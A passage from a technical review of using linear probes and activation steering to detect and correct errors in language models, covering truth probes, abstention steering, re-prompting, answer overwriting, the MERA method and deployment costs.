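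The direction was already active at the altered number. In one of the model's own solutions, the direction was also highly active at an error that the model never corrected. If this happened regularly, it would be evidence that the model detects some errors without acting on them. But this is only one example, and the researcher did not measure how often the direction is inactive at errors or active where there are none.

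The direction may also represent surprise instead of error. An arbitrary change to a number usually produces an unlikely token, and the filter removed the pairs where the model had not reacted. Comparing plausible mistakes with correct but unexpected numbers would help test this. If the direction responded more to the unexpected correct numbers, it would be a poor detector of models' typical mistakes, which are tokens the model assigns high probability.

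### The features behind a truth probe

A truth probe adds up evidence from many parts of a hidden state, and the model may use some of them and not others. Tiwari and colleagues separated these parts with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the hidden state as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by the feature's current activity $f_i$. The score of a probe with weights *w* then splits in the same way:

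$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

One study ranked the 16,384 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B twice, first by how closely each feature aligns with the probe ($|w \cdot d_i|$), and then by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

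The model's task was to label factual statements, under instructions to answer deceptively. The researchers removed sets of features and counted how many labels changed:

| What they removed | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
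| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Using 54 shared features instead of 16 raised the share of changed labels to 27%. Features that only the probe ranked highly changed about 6% of the labels. The gap was narrower on held-out statements, where 28 shared features changed 12.2% of the labels and 28 probe-only features changed 8.5%.

The probe direction affects the model's output, but the probe's weights are a poor guide to which features are responsible, partly because alignment ignores how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. The set in the second row, which takes activity into account, had nearly three times the effect of the most aligned features. Anyone using a sparse autoencoder to explain a probe should therefore rank features by their actual contributions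 to the probe's score.

In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%. It changed 86 labels from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". This imbalance arose partly because the model had originally labelled 710 of the statements "True". The fall in accuracy implies that about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a right label with a wrong one.

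At least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" must therefore have affected true statements. If half of the 800 statements were true, the removal changed at least 22% of the "True" labels on true statements and at most 4% of those on false ones. This pattern is consistent with the features supporting the label "True" when a statement is true, but it isn't conclusive. The instructions to deceive may have made the model less certain how to label true statements, in which case a general push towards "False" would change those labels first.

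The size of the effect also depends on the number of features removed. It peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features had the opposite effect. The effect also varied by type of statement, and removing the smaller set of 16 changed 24% of labels on Spanish–English translations but none on classes of animals.

### Abstaining

Steering has had some of its largest effects on the decision to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second much better than the difficulty of the question did. When the probability of its chosen answer was 0.1 higher, it abstained about 12 percentage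 points less often. When the researchers told the models to abstain below a stated confidence threshold, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose.

The link between first-round confidence and later abstention is only a correlation, so the researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, half with a large gap between the probabilities of its best option and of abstaining, and half with a small gap. The steering vector was the difference between the two halves' average hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They scaled this vector to up to 6% of the length of a typical hidden state and added it to the hidden states at one layer at a time on 500 other questions.

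Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the four answers, and 26% to a change in the confidence threshold for answering.

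The 67% is less informative than it seems. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than any of the other four. A shift of probability between abstaining and answering is therefore almost the same thing as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The steering vector has a similar weakness. The researchers selected its examples partly by the probability of abstaining, so it may represent the choice between answering and abstaining more than confidence in an answer. A vector built from the first round, where abstaining wasn't an option, would better test whether confidence itself drives the decision.

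The signal also had little to do with whether Gemma was right. Probes on the hidden states before the answer explained 58% of the variation in the model's confidence, but their AUROC for correctness was only 0.59. Steering towards low confidence also removed right and wrong answers in similar numbers. On 1,000 questions, the strongest push towards high confidence would leave about 499 right and 431 wrong answers, and the strongest push towards low confidence about 198 right and 137 wrong. Moving from the first setting to the second would avoid 294 wrong answers but lose 301 right ones.

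Steering can also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions that runs from a good probe to the plain difference between class means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the difference between the class means, $\Sigma_W$ measures how much the hidden states vary within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives little weight to directions in which the states vary widely, which suits a probe. As λ grows, the result approaches Δμ.

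The best probe and the difference between class means can point in very different directions, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 0.2), and the variance within each class is 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The best probe is then proportional to (1, 20), because the second axis is much less noisy. Its AUROC is 0.94, compared with 0.77 for the mean difference, and the cosine between the two directions is only 0.24. If behaviour responds only to the component of a push along the mean difference, steering with the probe is about 24% as effective as an equally large push along the mean difference.

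Sadeghi and Becker found much the same in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had 0.60 to 0.89. To compare the directions as steering vectors, they scaled them so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probe for truthfulness then had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. In 59 of 60 cases across layers, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

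The advantage was less clear for sentiment. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. Most of these gains shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same kind of text.

Failing to steer a model with a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, especially if nobody has tried steering with the mean difference. For example, a carry probe may give most of its weight to a low-noise coordinate that later layers hardly use, while the model uses a noisier one.

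The study also steered the three models towards "unknown" on questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. It sorted wrong answers by how consistently the model gave them. In an uncertain error, at most two of five further samples repeated the wrong answer. In a confident error, at least four did. None of the samples was correct in either case. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the abstention rate:

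| Type of answer before steering | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering made the models withhold many uncertain errors, far more than a random perturbation with the same side effects did. But it had about as little effect on confident errors as on correct answers. Probes also have difficulty distinguishing wrong answers that a model gives consistently from correct ones.

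Steering rarely corrected an error, even when at least one of the five samples had contained the right answer. It corrected 11% of such errors for Llama and 3% for each of the other models, while a random direction corrected 6% to 9%. With only 33 to 71 of these errors per model, the differences could easily be chance. The steering direction mainly separated questions the model declines from questions it answers correctly, because the model had already abstained on 68% to 92% of the "unknown" examples used to derive it. This made the direction poorly suited to finding missing knowledge.

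## Acting when a probe flags an error

Someone running a model can respond to a flag by asking the model again, overwriting the answer, steering the hidden states, or withholding the answer and passing the question on. Most of these responses fix some flagged errors but also spoil some right answers that the probe flagged by mistake. Suppose a share *P* of the flags are real errors, and a response corrects a share *c* of those errors and spoils a share *d* of the flagged right answers. The average gain per flag is

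$$Pc - (1-P)\,d$$

so the response raises accuracy only if *P* is above *d*/(*c* + *d*). Asking again can pay off even when most flags are false alarms, as long as it rarely spoils a right answer. Overwriting always changes the answer, so most of the flags have to be real.

### Asking again

Sun and colleagues tried re-prompting on the 685 word-problem steps where their detector flagged 178 wrong results and 22 right ones. After each flagged step they added a short message and repeated the equation up to the equals sign, so that Gemma had to write the result again. They tried five messages:

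| What the message said | Flagged errors corrected (of 178) | Flagged right steps kept (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| The step looks suspicious | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
| The step looks incorrect | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
| The calculation is incorrect | 18 (10.1%) | 22 |
| The step is definitely wrong | 16 (9.0%) | 21 |
| "I made an error", then a promise to add step by step | 11 (6.2%) | 22 |

The 21 corrections are only 6% to 8% of all the wrong steps, depending on how many of the 685 were wrong. Correcting the same share in ordinary use, where about 6% of Gemma's steps are wrong, would lower the error rate by less than half a percentage point. Re-prompting spoiled none of the 22 right steps, but with so few steps, the true share spoiled could be as high as 13%. At that rate, re-prompting would help only if more than half of the flagged steps were actually wrong.

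The message about adding step by step did worst, perhaps because Gemma still had to write the total straight after the equals sign, with no room for any steps. Letting it add column by column would be a better test of asking again, because each carry would appear in the text.

Wen and colleagues tried re-prompting on sums of three ten-digit numbers, with much worse results. Whenever a ground-truth probe's prediction differed from the digit the model wrote, they inserted a message that the step looked incorrect, repeated the sum and the digits so far, and had the model write the digit again. In Qwen3-4B this fixed 0.08% of the wrong digits, and the share of right digits fell from 86.26% to 79.90%. According to the same table, the model kept 99.98% of its right digits. Together, the rates for fixed and kept digits would leave accuracy almost unchanged, so either these rates omit damage elsewhere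 in the answer or one of the published figures is wrong.

In the other two models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-8B, re-prompting fixed 17.57% and 8.43% of the wrong digits, but it also spoiled 8.7% and 6.2% of the right ones, which are far more common. A probe of the same design disagreed with only 2.7% and 1.1% of the right digits. Most of the spoiled digits were therefore probably written after the inserted message, rather than being the ones the probe flagged.

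The main difference between the two experiments may be that Gemma 2 2B rewrote a short total from its first digit, while Wen and colleagues' models had to continue a half-written number. Sun and colleagues also looked for damage only in the flagged step, whereas Wen and colleagues counted every digit. Wen and colleagues blame high-confidence errors and the stored hidden states of the earlier text, which still influence the model after the message. In both experiments, the second attempt also starts from the same numbers, so a carry that was hard to determine is just as hard the second time.

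Asking a model to review all its answers can lower its accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had Llama 3.1 8B criticise and revise its own answers to 1,273 medical exam questions. It corrected 133 wrong answers (about 34% of them) but changed 208 right ones (about 24%) to wrong, so accuracy fell from 68.9% to 63.0%. At these rates, revision would raise accuracy only if more than 41% of the original answers were wrong.

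### Overwriting the answer

The simplest way to overwrite a digit is to replace it with the ground-truth probe's prediction. The consistency check by Wen and colleagues overwrites a digit only if it doesn't fit the decoded raw sum and carry potential. For each digit, the check works as follows:

1. One probe predicts the last digit of the raw sum.
2. A second probe estimates the carry potential.
3. The plausible carries are all the whole numbers one can get by rounding down a value within a set tolerance of that estimate.
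4. If the raw sum plus any plausible carry ends in the printed digit, the digit stays.
5. Otherwise, the last digit of the raw sum plus the rounded-down estimate replaces it.

For the hundreds digit of 327 + 471, the raw sum is 7 and the true potential is 0.98. The table shows what the check would do with two invented estimates of the potential:

| Printed digit | Estimated potential | Tolerance | Plausible carries | Result |
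|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (wrong) | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 7 replaces 8, error corrected |
| 8 (wrong) | 0.93 | 0.1 | 0 and 1 | 8 stays, error missed |
| 7 (right) | 1.02 | 0 | 1 | 8 replaces 7, new error |
| 7 (right) | 1.02 | 0.1 | 0 and 1 | 7 stays |

The tolerance prevents new errors at close carries, but it also stops the check from correcting many errors there. An estimate of 0.85 would still correct the wrong 8, because the range from 0.75 to 0.95 allows only a carry of 0.

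Every correct digit that the check flags becomes wrong, so *d* is 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, about 87% of the flagged errors were corrected. At that rate, accuracy rises if more than 53% of the flags are real errors, and about 75% were. With no tolerance, 59% of the flags were real errors and the break-even point was 54%, so accuracy rose by only one point, to 87.27%.

The next table gives the share of digits that were right, then the share of totals that were entirely right. Steering here means using a linear probe to predict a digit, then adding that digit's weight vector to the final hidden state.

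| Response | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% / 28.1% | 72.9% / 31.7% | 93.3% / 56.3% |
| Re-prompting | 79.9% / 26.1% | 71.4% / 32.1% | 88.1% / 53.6% |
| Steering | 88.3% / 28.2% | 82.1% / 30.1% | 94.7% / 57.7% |
| Plain replacement | 89.1% / 30.0% | 85.0% / 37.8% | 95.5% / 64.4% |
| Consistency check, tolerance 0.1 | 89.6% / 32.4% | 84.9% / 35.8% | 94.6% / 57.1% |

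The consistency check did best on Qwen3-4B, but with 1,000 test sums its lead over plain replacement could be chance. On Qwen3-8B, plain replacement was clearly better. It is also simpler, so it suits someone who only wants more accurate sums. Wen and colleagues value the check mainly as evidence that the model still holds the right components when it prints a wrong digit.

To see which probe's errors hurt the check more, they replaced each probe in turn with the true value, using no tolerance. Digit accuracy was 86.7% with both probes, 90.5% with the true raw sum and 96.0% with the true carry. Errors in the carry probe therefore hurt accuracy more, mainly because they make the check overwrite correct digits. The two probes matter about equally for correcting wrong digits: the check corrected 42.3% of them with both probes, 65.4% with the true raw sum and 69.3% with the true carry.

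### Steering only as far as necessary

A fixed push to the hidden state can be too weak for some answers and too strong for others. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) use a probe to set the size of the push. They call their method MERA, for "mechanistic error reduction with abstention", where abstention means leaving the hidden state unchanged, not declining to answer.

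MERA is designed for tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". A linear probe at each layer estimates the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The method then looks for the shortest vector *v* that brings this estimate down to a threshold α:

$$\min_v\ \lVert v\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (h+v) \le \alpha$$

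Only the part of *v* along the probe's weights *w* changes the estimate, so any other part would make *v* longer without helping. The solution is

$$v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w \cdot h \le \alpha \\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha - w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w & \text{if } w \cdot h > \alpha \end{cases}$$

Suppose *w* = (0.3, 0.4), *h* = (1, 1) and α = 0.2. The estimated error is 0.7, which exceeds α by 0.5, and *w* · *w* is 0.25. The method therefore adds −2 times *w*, or (−0.6, −0.8), to *h*. The new state is (0.4, 0.2), and its estimated error is 0.2. If the original estimate had been 0.15, the method would not have changed the state.

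Anyone implementing this should use the two-case formula, because the paper's one-line version has a sign error. It takes the maximum of zero and (α − *w* · *h*)/(*w* · *w*) when it should take the minimum, so it gives zero whenever the estimated error is too high.

A lower estimate does not guarantee a better answer, because the model may not use the direction that the probe found. Hedström and colleagues therefore calibrate α on separate labelled examples. They try ten values between 0 and 1, measure how much each changes the model's accuracy, and keep the best one only if its gain exceeds a safety margin:

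$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here *K* is the number of values tried, *N* is the number of calibration examples and δ is the accepted risk of a false improvement. If no value passes, the method never steers on that task. With ten values and a risk of 1%, the gain must exceed 12 percentage points with 250 examples and 6 points with 1,000. Strictly, the margin should be twice as large, because steering can change the score on an example by 1 in either direction.

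Hedström and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on five tasks, reading the model's answer in two ways, for a total of 60 results. They report the share of errors that steering removed or, if accuracy fell, the share of right answers it lost, so going from 60% to 80% accuracy scores 0.5. MERA improved 24 of the 60 results, left 34 unchanged and made two slightly worse (−0.01). Adding the weights of a logistic probe at a fixed strength was much riskier, with scores ranging from +0.88 down to −1.00 (no right answers left).

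The gains depended heavily on the task. MERA improved 21 of 36 results on spam, yes-or-no questions and sentiment, but only 3 of 24 on exam questions. The simpler tasks may be easier to improve because a small model often favours one label whatever the input, so steering it towards the other label fixes many errors at once. Hedström and colleagues warn that steering for one task could harm the model's other abilities.

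Longer answers are harder still, because the method can intervene at every token and the changes accumulate. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applied MERA's rule to open-ended text. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the rule eliminated the intended behaviour in two Llama models, and the perplexity of their text reached 13.6 and 27.5, compared with 5.8 and 5.0 for a fixed push. One answer from Gemma 2 2B broke down into repetitions of "here". The test was not entirely fair, because Vogels and colleagues used a difference of class means and a threshold calibrated on spam messages. On questions designed to provoke false claims, the same rule steered as well as their own method, and the text stayed readable.

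### Withholding the answer or passing it on

Liu compared several responses on the same medical questions. The steering experiments targeted questions that Llama usually answers correctly when it tries several times. The changes below are in percentage points, measured against baselines that differ slightly because of the sampling settings:

| Response | Change in accuracy | Answers generated per question |
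|---|---|---|
| Self-criticism and revision | −5.9 | 1, with revision |
| Fixed steering against this kind of error | −0.2 | 1 |
| Editing hidden states with a small trained network | +2.8 | 1 |
| Withholding the 40% of answers that a probe rates worst | +5.5 on the rest | 1 |
| Letting the probe choose among ten answers | +5.3 | 10 |
| Majority vote among ten answers | +7.4 | 10 |

None of the 29 fixed-steering settings reliably improved accuracy, although steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the runs that Liu examined in detail. The direction that marked these errors overlapped heavily with the general difference between right and wrong answers, so steering along it probably disturbed useful computation too.

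Withholding flagged answers can raise the accuracy of those that remain, but a weak detector also withholds many correct answers. The probe had an AUROC of only 0.61. Based on the reported accuracies, withholding 40% of the answers would avoid about 211 wrong ones but lose about 298 right ones. Majority voting reached nearly the same accuracy (72.7%, compared with 72.3%) without withholding any answers, but it required ten times as much computation for generation.

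Passing the withheld questions to a specialist or a stronger model would raise overall accuracy if more than 59% of the new answers were right, which was Llama's own accuracy on those questions. If 90% were right, overall accuracy would rise from 67% to 79%. Asking Llama to revise its answers to the withheld questions would gain almost nothing, because about 41% of them were wrong, which is roughly the break-even point for revision.

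Software around the model can withhold a flagged answer without changing the hidden states. Steering the model towards "unknown" makes sense only if the model should express the uncertainty itself, and it risks making the model refuse questions it can answer, as *Dr. No* (2026) warns for models that take images and text. Sadeghi and Becker reduced this problem by steering only when a probe flagged the question. This raised abstention on uncertain errors by 29 points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 points when they steered every question at strengths that lost equally many correct answers.

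A gate can also vary the strength of the push. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, mix the original state with the steered one:

$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

Here *T*(*h*) is the steered state, and *g* is a probe's estimate of the probability that *h* needs steering. The probe is trained to separate unwanted examples from neutral ones that should stay as they are. The method was developed to reduce toxic text, but an error detector could also supply *g*.

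### Running costs and upkeep

A linear probe does very little arithmetic. For Gemma 2 2B it takes 2,304 multiplications, compared with billions for the model to produce one token. Most of the added time comes from copying hidden states out of the model and running separate code on them. Khatri measured the added time for the Undercurrent library with GPT-2, a small older model, on a laptop processor. Eight MLP probes that had to finish before the next token added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds the model needed. Khatri has not yet measured the share on a graphics card, but it would be larger because the model runs much faster there. If a token took 10 milliseconds and the probes were no faster, they would add 13%.

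A probe can instead run in the background, which avoids the delay but may flag an error too late. When one background probe needed 100 milliseconds per hidden state, about twice as long as the model needed per token, the system had to either skip roughly half the states or generate text at less than half its normal speed.

Delays matter more on a server that processes many users' requests together. If the server waits for one user's probe, every request in the batch waits too. With vLLM, a widely used program for this, Undercurrent can stop a response only after at least one more token. If the model is working out a sum, it may have written the wrong digit by then. The current version of Undercurrent can only stop a response, so anyone who wants to re-prompt, overwrite or steer has to write the code for that themselves.

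The live system has to read the same vector the probe was trained on. In vLLM's version of Llama, a layer returns its MLP output and the rest of the residual stream separately, so code that takes only the first value gives the probe the wrong input. Khatri tests for this mistake by running the same prompt through vLLM and a standard library and comparing the hidden states. Storing the layer, token position and type of vector with the probe's weights makes such checks easier.

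A probe needs retesting after every model update. Khatri warns that probes can deteriorate with a new version of the model, a new prompt template or a new subject. The correct answers in the training data remain valid after an update, but the labels for what the model answered and whether it was right do not, because the new version makes different mistakes. The threshold also has to be set again. Collecting the new examples can take much longer than training the probe. Sun and colleagues' longest training run took one hour, but generating the word-problem answers took 90 hours of graphics-card time.

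After a model update, the old probe may still be a useful starting point. When Sadeghi and Becker applied one model's probe for "unknown" to another model, its AUROC gain over chance (0.5) was 89% to 96% of the gain from the second model's own probe. Steering directions transferred less well, producing 30% to 79% of the effect of the second model's own direction. A system that steers therefore probably needs more work after an update than one that only flags errors.

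### When to use a calculator instead

For a plain sum, a calculator is better than any of these responses. Sun and colleagues' word-problem steps all have the form a + b = c, so a few lines of code could add the two numbers and replace every wrong total, including those their detector missed. Code could also replace Wen and colleagues' most accurate correction, which needed the true carry, because a program that can compute the carry can compute the whole total.

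A calculator needs the right numbers, and extracting them from free-form reasoning can fail. Neither a calculator nor a probe trained only to check sums can detect that the model added two numbers it should have multiplied.

Other tasks have external checks, such as running tests on code or looking up reference numbers in a catalogue. If a check is quick and reliable, running it on every answer is better than letting a probe decide which answers to check. A probe is more useful when the check is slow or expensive, such as review by a human expert, or when there is nothing to check yet, such as before a model has written any code.
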